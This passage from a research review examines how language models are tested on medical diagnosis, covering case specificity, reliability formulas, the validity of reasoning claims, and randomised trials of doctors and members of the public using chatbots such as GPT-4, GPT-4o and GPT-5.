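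Most studies combine several restrictions, some of which raise the score while others lower it. The 64% in Kanjee's study came from polished narratives, which probably raised it, and from a model that is long out of date, which lowered it relative to current models. The result can't be called conservative or inflated without knowing which effect is larger.

The effects measured in this section's experiments can't simply be subtracted from another study's score. GPT-4 lost 22 points when Johri and colleagues replaced complete vignettes with conversations and offered no options, but that doesn't mean it would have scored 42% on Kanjee's conferences if it had had to ask for the facts. The cases were different, and the effects may overlap, because a model given a bare list of findings is already missing some of the facts it might have failed to ask about.

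A team could measure the combined effect by testing one model on the same cases under every combination of restrictions. Three restrictions, such as polished text, no search and all the facts given at once, make eight combinations. Testing 40 cases would therefore take 320 runs, fewer than the 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health study.

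## Whether a score measures diagnostic reasoning

Even a test free of these restrictions would produce only a count of correct diagnoses. Authors and readers often go further and conclude that the model reasons well. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model named the right diagnosis in most of the cases.
2. Naming the right diagnosis requires reasoning.
3. Reasoning well on these cases reflects a general ability.
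4. Therefore, the model reasons well about diagnosis.

A small sample, a lenient grader or prior exposure to the cases can weaken the first premise. The other two premises are claims about what diagnosis involves, which psychologists began testing on doctors decades before chatbots.

### Whether a right diagnosis requires reasoning

An early theory was that doctors diagnose by testing hypotheses. A doctor who sees the farmer with the fever thinks of a few possible diseases almost at once, then looks for the findings each would predict, for instance by asking about raw milk. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, explained why psychologists came to doubt that this method distinguishes good diagnosticians. Unsuccessful doctors test hypotheses too, so accuracy seems to depend less on strategy than on knowledge of the diseases. Experts often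 recognise a familiar disease without testing hypotheses, either because the patient resembles one they remember or because the findings fit a general picture built up over many patients.

Elstein and Schwarz concluded that doctors recognise easy cases and work through hard ones, and that the doctor's knowledge determines which cases are easy. A doctor in a sheep-farming district might recognise brucellosis immediately, while a city doctor has to work through the possibilities. Both write down the same diagnosis, so nobody could tell from the answer which of them had reasoned it out.

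*Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (1981) compared students at several stages of training with practising doctors. Diagnoses and treatment decisions improved with education, but most measures of how the students worked did not change. Only one of these measures, a score for which diseases they considered, rose with both education and accuracy.

These findings create a problem for the second premise. If quick recognition doesn't count as reasoning, experts often reach the right diagnosis without reasoning, and a model could too. If it does count, the premise is easier to defend but claims much less, since matching a patient to a familiar pattern is what critics accuse language models of doing. A model can also be right because it remembers the published case, which few people would call reasoning under either definition.

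### Whether success on one case carries over to the next

Medical schools once hoped to measure a general skill at solving clinical problems. They used patient management problems, long written simulations in which a candidate chose what to do at each step and examiners scored the sequence of choices. *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) recounts that a candidate's performance on one case poorly predicted performance on any other, even within the same field. Researchers have since found the same with practically every method of examining doctors.

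The name for this finding, case specificity, goes back to *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). The usual explanation is that solving a clinical problem depends heavily on knowing about that problem. Experience treating brucellosis helps a doctor with the farmer but not with a child's rash. *A history of assessment in medical education* (Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, 2020) adds that, to examiners' surprise, scores carry over poorly between topics but very well between formats, so students who do well on open questions about a topic also do well on multiple-choice questions about it.

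Many educators were slow to give up the idea of a general skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who complained in 1985 that professional evaluators were still pursuing "that chimera" even though a great many studies had all reported the same findings.

*Understanding context specificity* (2020) describes how a doctor can reach different diagnoses for two patients with the same symptoms, findings and disease, because something else about the situation differs. A wrong suggestion from an imaginary colleague had a similar effect on GPT-4V Turbo.

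### How many cases a dependable examination needs

Examiners use generalisability theory to work out how far a candidate's score depends on the candidate and how far on the cases. It splits the variation in scores into parts. Here are invented marks out of 10 for two doctors on two cases:

| | Brucellosis | Heart failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural doctor | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Heart specialist | 5 | 9 | 7 |

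The two doctors have the same average score, and so do the two cases. All the variation comes from the interaction between person and case, because each doctor does better on a different case. If the rural doctor had scored 9 on both cases and the specialist 5 on both, all the variation would have come from the person. If both doctors had scored 9 on brucellosis and 5 on heart failure, it would all have come from the difficulty of the cases.

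When every candidate takes the same *n* cases, the reliability of their average scores is

reliability = σ²(person) / [σ²(person) + σ²(person × case) / *n*]

σ² stands for variance, and the interaction term also absorbs random error. The result ranges from 0, when the differences between candidates' averages are all noise, to 1, when they all reflect lasting differences between candidates. The formula omits case difficulty because it affects everyone equally, but it becomes a source of error when candidates get different cases.

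In the examination for intensive care specialists in Australia and New Zealand, each candidate examines two real patients for 20 minutes each, and a different pair of examiners marks each case. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 296 attempts. Marks from the two examiners who watched the same case correlated at 0.91, after they had discussed them, but a candidate's marks on the two cases correlated at only 0.30.

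The variance was 0.651 for candidates, 1.653 for cases (difficulty and interaction together) and 0.304 for examiners and other error. With two examiners per case, the published results fit this formula:

reliability = 0.651 / [0.651 + 1.653/*n* + 0.304/(2*n*)]

For two cases, the denominator is 0.651 + 0.827 + 0.076, or 1.554, and the reliability is 0.42. The usual target for examinations that decide careers is 0.8, which would take 11 cases here. Adding examiners would hardly help, since even an unlimited number watching the same two cases would raise the reliability only to 0.44.

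Eleven cases would take 3 hours and 40 minutes, which fits the three-to-four-hour minimum that van der Vleuten and colleagues give for medical examinations in general. Short written cases are more efficient. According to *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to one such format, 20 cases with 60 questions fit into an hour and reach a reliability above 0.75.

In other examinations, differences between the people tested can account for little of the variation in scores. In *Applying generalized theory to optimize the quality*, a study of 73 French medical students, differences between students accounted for 8% of the variation in clinical skills scores, the difficulty of the stations for 24%, and the interaction between student and station for 28%. The rest was unexplained.

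The case may not be the right unit. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating students, each with about 35 written cases. About 80% of the error came from differences between questions on the same case, and little from differences between cases. A student who chose the right test for a patient could easily choose the wrong treatment. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study, found a similar pattern. Performance is still specific, but to something narrower than a patient, perhaps a single decision.

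### Whether the same holds for language models

The figure of 11 cases doesn't transfer to chatbots because it depends on how much these candidates differed from one another and on which patients they met. A model's training text covers far more diseases than any doctor has treated, so its knowledge may be more even than a doctor's, or its gaps may lie in unexpected places.

Some evidence suggests that a model's success depends strongly on the case. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient with asthma far more often than the one with ketoacidosis. GPT-4, though weaker overall, did better than o1-preview on five of the 70 NEJM conference cases that both diagnosed. That looks like an interaction between model and case, although some of the five results could be due to luck in a single run.

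Rao and colleagues found that some of their 29 vignettes were hard for every developer's models and others were easier. They took this to suggest broad limitations in reasoning rather than gaps in particular fields. Shared difficulty is weak evidence for that, because all the developers train on much the same public text and their models could share the same gaps in knowledge. A disputable answer key would also make a vignette hard for every model. To measure case specificity, the team would have to report how much each model's strengths and weaknesses differed from the common pattern.

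The Canadian results give a rough estimate of how much information the nine or so questions per vignette provide. The student-by-case interaction had a variance of 0.0195 and the student-by-question interaction 0.1106, which gives a within-case correlation of about 0.15. If models behaved like the students, Rao's 258 questions would be worth about 120 independent ones, compared with 29 if each vignette counted as a single question.

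High reliability would still not establish that a test measures reasoning. Twenty-one models of very different ages and sizes are easy to rank consistently, so a test of some other skill, such as spelling, might also do it.

### What it takes to show that a test measures reasoning

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Nobody can observe clinical reasoning directly, so researchers check whether scores follow the pattern expected if the test measured it. For example, Schuwirth and van der Vleuten note that if experts solve clinical problems better than less experienced doctors, they should score higher. On patient management problems, people of intermediate experience sometimes outscored the experts, which counted against the test's validity.

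The same check gives a mixed result for the R-IDEA scale, on which o1-preview scored almost perfectly. Attending physicians scored higher than residents, as they should, but their responses also contained incorrect reasoning more often, when they should have contained it less often. Brodeur and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of how doctors document their reasoning, which fits the results better than calling it a measure of how well they reason.

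The check can't be done for PrIME-LLM, Rao's combined score, because no doctors took the test. Newer models usually outscored older ones from the same developer, but they would probably do so on almost any test.

Some educators think this standard is wrong for examinations. Robert Ebel argued in the 1980s that validity comes from building the test carefully out of questions that matter in themselves. The MSD vignettes do fairly well by Ebel's standard. Clinical experts wrote and reviewed them, and doctors need to be able to say which diseases might explain a patient's chest pain, whatever that ability is called.

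Rao and colleagues argue that multiple-choice licensing examinations misrepresent the demands of clinical reasoning. Research on students partly contradicts this. Van der Vleuten and colleagues report strong correlations between scores on multiple-choice questions and on complex patient simulations, and conclude that the task matters more than the form of the answer. But those correlations were found in people. A student who picks the right option has usually learned the medicine in a way that also helps with treating patients, and the same may not be true of a model that has read thousands of practice questions.

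### Answers, justifications and processes

A chatbot might answer "brucellosis" and justify it with a paragraph about raw goat's milk, sweats and the swollen testicle. The model might have weighed all these findings, or it might have linked goat's milk to brucellosis and written the rest because medical explanations usually look like that. The paragraph could be identical in both cases, so it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

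Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, tested how well the quality of an explanation tracks the quality of the diagnosis. They took 40 case reports of rare diseases and prepared five versions of each, with progressively fewer clues. Doctors rated the replies of GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, on seven qualities from 0 to 1. On the versions with the fewest clues, diagnostic precision fell to 0.45, while GPT-4o-mini's communication score was still 0.88. GPT-4o-mini could hardly have been expected to diagnose patients without the decisive clues, but its explanations remained confident and well organised, so a reader would have had little warning that a diagnosis might be wrong.

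The depth of the justification correlated with diagnostic precision at 0.69, so a correct answer was more likely, though not guaranteed, when the justification was thorough.

The researchers also found replies in which the written reasoning didn't match the answer. In one, HuatuoGPT's reasoning contained clues to pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. The written reasoning is therefore not a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but the mismatch doesn't show what the real process was. To find out, researchers would have to change a step in the reasoning, or a clue in the case, and see whether the answer changed with it. Both models were small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

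A good explanation can mislead language models that grade other models. Ajmal M. and colleagues collected 142 replies that doctors had marked as failures and gave them to four models to grade, along with the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. This result doesn't discredit the grading in CPC-Bench, where GPT-4.1 had the easier task of checking whether a list contained a named disease.

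Doctors' explanations have the same weakness. Schauber, Hecht and Nouns, in *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation*, cite research suggesting that experts may lack insight into how they reach their judgments. A doctor who recognised brucellosis immediately can still write an explanation that reads as if they had weighed every alternative.

### Two conclusions from April 2026

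On 13 April 2026, Rao and colleagues concluded that current models "lack the reasoning processes needed for safe clinical use". On 30 April, Brodeur and colleagues concluded that models had "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". The two studies differed mainly in their tests rather than in the strength of their models. Rao's 21 models included o1, the full release of the model that Brodeur's team mainly tested in preview.

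| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Select every correct option at each stage of a vignette | Write a ranked list of diagnoses for a full case |
| A list of possible diagnoses succeeds if it | Has every correct option and no incorrect one | Contains the reference diagnosis |
| Human comparison | None | Hundreds of doctors across several experiments |
| Reasoning before the answer | Optional settings off | Built into the model |

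The same answer can succeed or fail depending only on the scoring rule. The list for the farmer began with tuberculosis, brucellosis, an infected heart valve and lymphoma. Brodeur's graders would give it full marks for containing brucellosis. In Rao's study, it would fail if the answer key also included Q fever or left out lymphoma. Both rules are defensible. Brodeur's measures whether the list would remind the doctor of the right disease, while Rao's measures whether the model separated possible from impossible diseases exactly as the key does.

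The comparison with doctors explains more of the disagreement. Brodeur compares model performance with that of doctors, while Rao scores it against an answer key. A model can beat most doctors and still fail most of Rao's questions if doctors would fail them too. Rao and colleagues wrote that clinicians preserve uncertainty while models settle too early on one answer, but their data contain no clinicians. Elstein and Schwarz report that doctors can also quickly commit to one hypothesis and often revise their opinions less than the evidence warrants.

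Two of Brodeur's other experiments tested how models handle uncertainty and choose tests, where Rao's models were weak. In the first, 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 or slightly better, and the human estimates varied much more widely than those of either model. In the second, o1-preview chose the next test for 136 NEJM conferences. Two doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. But the first experiment used only five cases, and an NEJM conference supplies far more information than the opening of an MSD vignette.

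The two teams largely agree on practical matters. The models Rao's team tested did well on final diagnosis, which is close to what Brodeur's team measured, and o1-preview showed no clear improvement on the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Brodeur and colleagues called for prospective trials before anyone relies on such tools in patient care. Marc Succi of Rao's team told Euronews (2026) that off-the-shelf models were "not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment", and nothing in Brodeur's article contradicts that.

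The claim about reasoning processes is harder to reconcile with the evidence, including Rao's own. The team scored answers at several stages, which reveals more than scoring only the final diagnosis, but it doesn't directly measure the process that produced those answers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, the general practitioner Susana Manso García praised the study for directing attention to the reasoning process. She also noted that medical students had marked the answers and that PrIME-LLM has not been widely validated. Brodeur's wording is safer, because a model can eclipse a benchmark whatever process it uses. It becomes doubtful only when readers take it to mean that the model reasons like a doctor.

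Outside experts mostly read Brodeur's results more narrowly. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thought benchmark results can measure reasoning quality but not a system's safety. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a different medical model, believed models have saturated these benchmarks. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis* that the study assessed theoretical performance rather than clinical practice.

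The objection closest to case specificity came from Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who pointed out that Brodeur's team reported how often the model was right about emergency patients, but not where or for whom it failed. If its errors are concentrated among elderly patients or those with unusual symptoms, those patients have little reason to be reassured by a good average.

### Two meanings of "reasoning"

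Part of the dispute is about what "reasoning" means. On one view, reasoning well about diagnosis only means reliably getting varied cases right. Examiners already license doctors based on their performance, without knowing how their brains produced it. The research on doctors gives this view some support, because process measures distinguished students from doctors so poorly. There is a similar view in test theory, where Schauber and colleagues quote a psychometrician who regards abilities as "summaries of the data and nothing more".

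On the other view, an ability is a cause of good performance, and a model reasons only if it reaches the diagnosis because of what the findings imply. A model that merely links goat's milk to brucellosis will diagnose the farmer correctly, but it may give the same answer for a woman who drinks goat's milk and has lymphoma. Supporters of this view care about the process because it determines how the model performs on untested cases.

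Someone who holds the first view can reply that the woman with lymphoma is just another case, and that a model that misdiagnoses her is not reliable across varied cases. If a test includes enough patients like her, a bad process will produce wrong answers, and the two views will usually lead to the same verdict. The verdicts differ most when the cases are few and come from one source, because a model can then pass by relying on a crude association. To rule that out, a performance test needs more varied cases, and a test of process needs pairs of cases that differ in one decisive clue. A high score on 40 similar puzzles is therefore not enough on either view.

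## Trials in which people use the chatbot

A chatbot's answer can help a patient only if somebody acts on it. In most of the tests so far, researchers typed in the case and graded the reply. In ordinary use, a doctor or patient decides what to ask and whether to believe the reply. Several teams have studied this kind of use in randomised trials, though the participants worked on written or simulated cases, so no patient's care depended on the outcome.

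### Fifty doctors and six vignettes

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American doctors, 26 attendings and 24 residents. In late 2023, each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

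The vignettes came from the 105 cases in Berner and colleagues' 1994 comparison, which researchers have kept private so that nobody can memorise them. Four of the trial's authors each read at least 50 of the cases, and together they chose six, avoiding very rare diseases and cases with few plausible diagnoses. Nobody in the pilot sessions had finished more than six cases in an hour. The team also modernised the laboratory results and replaced phrases that pointed too clearly to a diagnosis. For example, they changed "livedo reticularis", the name of a skin pattern linked to particular diseases, to "purple, red, lacy rash".

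For each vignette, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 19. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of about half a mark. After adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this result excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so it does not show that GPT-4 made no difference.

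The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the six vignettes three times, using a prompt they had refined. Its median score was 92%, and it scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it (interval 2 to 30). Doctors who could consult GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, although all 22 whose chat logs survived had used it.

### Decisions about treatment

The same group's follow-up trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a more favourable result. It tested 92 doctors on five cases about management, or choosing tests and treatments. In one, a 72-year-old woman has short bouts of an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, and the doctor has to decide whether she needs a blood thinner. According to the first version of the article, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024),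 the team adapted the cases from a medical podcast for the trial, so neither GPT-4 nor the doctors had seen them in that form.

Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors using it. An expert panel had tried to list every reasonable point a doctor might make, and few people would mention them all, so the low percentages don't mean that the doctors gave poor care.

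This marking scheme favours long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage of having GPT-4 fell to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). But the adjustment may remove some of the real benefit, because having more good ideas can make an answer longer.

Wrong statements also lose no marks. In a sample answer from the trial's published supplement, GPT-4 says the woman has stage 2 kidney disease, which the vignette doesn't mention. The answer would still get full marks on that question for suggesting apixaban, a suitable blood thinner. The team did rate the answers separately for possible harm, and found the potential for severe harm in 7.7% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those from doctors without it.

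### Ten scenarios and the general public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that influenced their choice.

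The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also tested the three models directly on the full scenarios.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
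|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and they were significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts help explain why. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

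Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users named in their final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the users. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than the real users did. They also did poorly on different scenarios than real users. Real patients might therefore have produced quite different results in the tests described earlier in which a language model played the patient, such as the one by Johri and colleagues.

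### Newer models and trained doctors

The disappointing 2024 result led some of the same researchers to change how doctors used the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the same six vignettes to 70 other doctors and used the same marking scheme. The doctors pasted each vignette into a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with theirs. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI.

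That 75% came from the doctors' first answers, which the same doctors later revised, so there was no separate group without AI. Some of their improvement could have come from a second look at the case. These doctors also had more experience with chatbots than those in the earlier trial.

In Pakistan, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi gave doctors a course on language models before the experiment. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, it lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the model's mistakes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* then compared 58 of these doctors on up to six vignettes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Because both groups had taken the course, the difference measures the effect of GPT-4o access on trained doctors, not the effect of the training. The doctors' 42.6% without GPT-4o also left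 more room for improvement than the Americans' 74%.

Even after training, doctors using the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model did on its own. But LUMS reports that the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), a French-led trial, tested a newer model, GPT-5, with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on up to ten difficult kidney cases. Participants in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise them. The right diagnosis was among their first three in 57.5% of answers, compared with 37.2% in the other group and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

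The table puts these trials beside the first two. Its rows are not comparable with one another, because the cases and scoring differ.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (Goh) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 (Goh) | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 (Everett) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4o, trained doctors (Qazi) | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
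| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (Bentegeac) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Access to a model can improve doctors' scores, though the 2024 result is the exception in this group. But in most of the trials, doctors using the model did worse than the model alone.

### Why people score lower than the model they are using

Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, an article about the 2024 trial, suggests that many doctors disagreed with GPT-4's diagnosis or did not consider it. They may also have asked it poor questions, or the marking may have favoured GPT-4's writing style. Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations, but the other trials provide some evidence on each.

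The kidney trial is the best evidence that doctors fail to use good advice. The researchers had fixed GPT-5's suggestions in advance, so the suggestions did not depend on how well participants worded their questions. In 178 answers, the participant's first attempt was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these (48%) and left the other 93 wrong. The score depended only on whether the right diagnosis was on the list, so a fuller explanation could not raise GPT-5's score.

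These doctors may have been reasonably cautious, because they could not know which suggestions were correct. A doctor who accepted every suggestion would also have accepted GPT-5's mistakes. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was also right, so incorrect suggestions probably misled doctors more often than one time in 69.

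The transcripts show that incomplete questions mattered for the general public. They may have mattered for doctors too. When Everett's participants pasted in the whole vignette, they came within 2 to 8 points of GPT-4's own score, whereas the gap in the earlier trial was 16 points. But more information can also cause problems. When doctors answered first, GPT-4 received their diagnoses along with the vignette, and its own list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When GPT-4 answered first, its list included all three of a doctor's independent diagnoses in only 3%. A doctor is therefore more likely to get an independent second opinion by leaving their own diagnosis out of the question.

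The 2024 trial shows the effect of the marking most clearly. Of the 19 marks for each vignette, 12 were for findings that supported or opposed the three diagnoses, and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. A doctor who got everything else right but listed no opposing findings would score 13 out of 19, or 68%, below the median of either group. GPT-4 does not leave out explanations to save effort, but doctors may. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, told Stanford HAI that people who feel they have the diagnosis may not "waste time or space" explaining it.

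The trial's results for the final diagnosis alone are a little more favourable to GPT-4. Doctors who had it had 1.9 times the odds of making an at least partly correct diagnosis, though the interval, from 0.9 to 4.0, includes the possibility of no benefit.

Scoring may also have widened the gap between the models and their users in the trial with the public. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. People named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more had more chances to be right. The gap was about 60 points for naming a condition, but about 13 for choosing the level of care, where each answer had to be a single option.

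Scoring can't explain all of these gaps, since a gap remained in the kidney trial and in the choice of care. How much each explanation matters probably depends on who is using the model. Doctors can usually describe a case well but have their own opinions, while patients may not know which symptoms matter.

### More participants or more cases

Trials with people have two samples, one of participants and one of cases, and a large number of participants can't make up for a small number of cases.

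Suppose two groups of doctors work on the same cases, one with a chatbot and one without. The chatbot's estimated benefit is the difference between their average scores. Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would change if the trial were repeated with new doctors and new cases, is roughly

variance = 2σ²(person)/*p* + 2σ²(rest)/*n* + σ²(benefit)/*c*

Here *p* is the number of doctors in each group, *n* the number of answers from each group, and *c* the number of different cases. σ²(person) measures how much doctors differ in skill, and σ²(rest) covers the remaining variation between individual answers. σ²(benefit) measures how much the chatbot's true benefit differs from case to case. For example, the chatbot might help a lot with brucellosis and not at all with heart failure. There is no term for the difficulty of the cases because both groups get the same ones.

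Adding doctors increases *p* and *n*, so the first two terms shrink towards zero. The third stays the same, because it depends only on the number of cases.

The next table assumes that each doctor completes six cases and that the standard deviations are 5 points for doctors, 15 for the remaining variation and 10 for the benefit. The first two standard deviations are close to those Goh and colleagues assumed when planning their trial, and the third is invented.

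| Doctors per group | Different cases | 95% margin for these cases | 95% margin for similar cases in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 4.4 points | 9.1 points |
| 250 | 6 | 1.4 points | 8.1 points |
| 2,500 | 6 | 0.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 25 | 60 | 4.4 points | 5.1 points |

With six cases, recruiting a hundred times as many doctors would reduce the margin for similar cases only from 9.1 to 8.0 points. Spreading the original 25 doctors per group over 60 cases would reduce it to 5.1 points without increasing any doctor's workload.

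The statistical analysis in the 2024 trial allowed for some vignettes being harder than others but, as the article describes it, assumed that GPT-4's benefit was the same for each. The interval from −4 to 8 points therefore applies to those six vignettes. If the benefit varies between cases, the interval for other cases would be wider.

The benefit of using a chatbot may not vary much from case to case. In the management trial, scores differed greatly between the five cases (F = 102.3), but GPT-4's benefit did not differ significantly between them (F = 2.11, p = 0.08). Five cases are too few to settle the question. In the trial with the public, the main comparisons treated all 600 answers in a group as independent, although the answers concerned only ten scenarios. Bean and colleagues noted that results might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms.

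A Spanish trial used more cases but fewer doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. In a randomly selected subset of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed suggestions. The doctors listed the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). They could not use reference works in either condition, so the assistant might help less in a normal surgery. With 40 cases, this result is a better guide to other difficult cases than one based on six, but 13 volunteers are a small sample of doctors.

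The assistant also produced suggestions in the consultations where the doctors could not see them, so the researchers could check what happened when it was wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where it was visible and 39% where it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but if it is real, the assistant led doctors into some mistakes they would not have made alone. A test of the assistant by itself would have measured how often it was wrong, but not whether doctors would reject its wrong suggestions.

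## Tests on real patients

Researchers have also tested language models on the records of real patients, and a few have put them into working clinics. Recent models have mostly performed about as well as doctors in these tests, as they did on published cases, but their exact scores on published cases were poor predictors of their scores on real patients. Better diagnosis doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, and a large randomised trial in Kenya found no short-term improvement in patients' health.

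### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues, who had also tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the NEJM conferences, ran the experiment that most directly checks the journal results. They randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks and were then admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

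The team took text straight from each patient's record at three points in the visit. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently someone needs a doctor, the record contained little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note. The emergency doctor's notes, laboratory results and imaging reports came next, followed by doctors' admission notes. At each point, o1 (the full release of o1-preview), the older GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine listed up to five diagnoses.

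Two other internists, who had also graded the conferences, read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They graded all the lists on the Bond scale without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, so the blinding worked. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

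| | Triage | Emergency doctor's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| First doctor | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Second doctor | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the two doctors with 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the first doctor had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two points.

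Because the study selected patients at random and not for being instructive, common and dull illnesses appear about as often as they do on the wards. Random selection also makes the confidence interval easier to interpret. For o1 at triage, the interval of about 56% to 77% estimates the model's success rate among all the patients whom this department admitted to these services at around that time. It does not cover people whom the doctors sent home, so a model that suspected a serious disease in everybody would have lost little accuracy here, just as it would on the conferences.

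According to the first version of the paper by Brodeur and colleagues, the triage data also included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan. Some of the 81.6% may therefore come from correct diagnoses already in the records. The comparison with the two doctors is still fair because they read the same notes.

Two doctors are a small sample, though. Their scores differed by 5 to 9 points, so another pair might have matched o1 or fallen further behind it. They were reading about patients they had never met, in a specialty that was not their own. Before discussing their disagreements, the graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists they both marked. The exercise took place on paper and did not change any patient's care.

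Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs treatment first, whom to admit and what to do immediately. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models' diagnostic performance was not just an artefact of vignettes but "holds with real clinical data", and that deploying a model would not by itself improve care. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, he acknowledged that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The results from the 76 patients support his claim about real clinical data only for short records that a nurse or doctor has already written, at one hospital.

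### Earlier and weaker results on medical records

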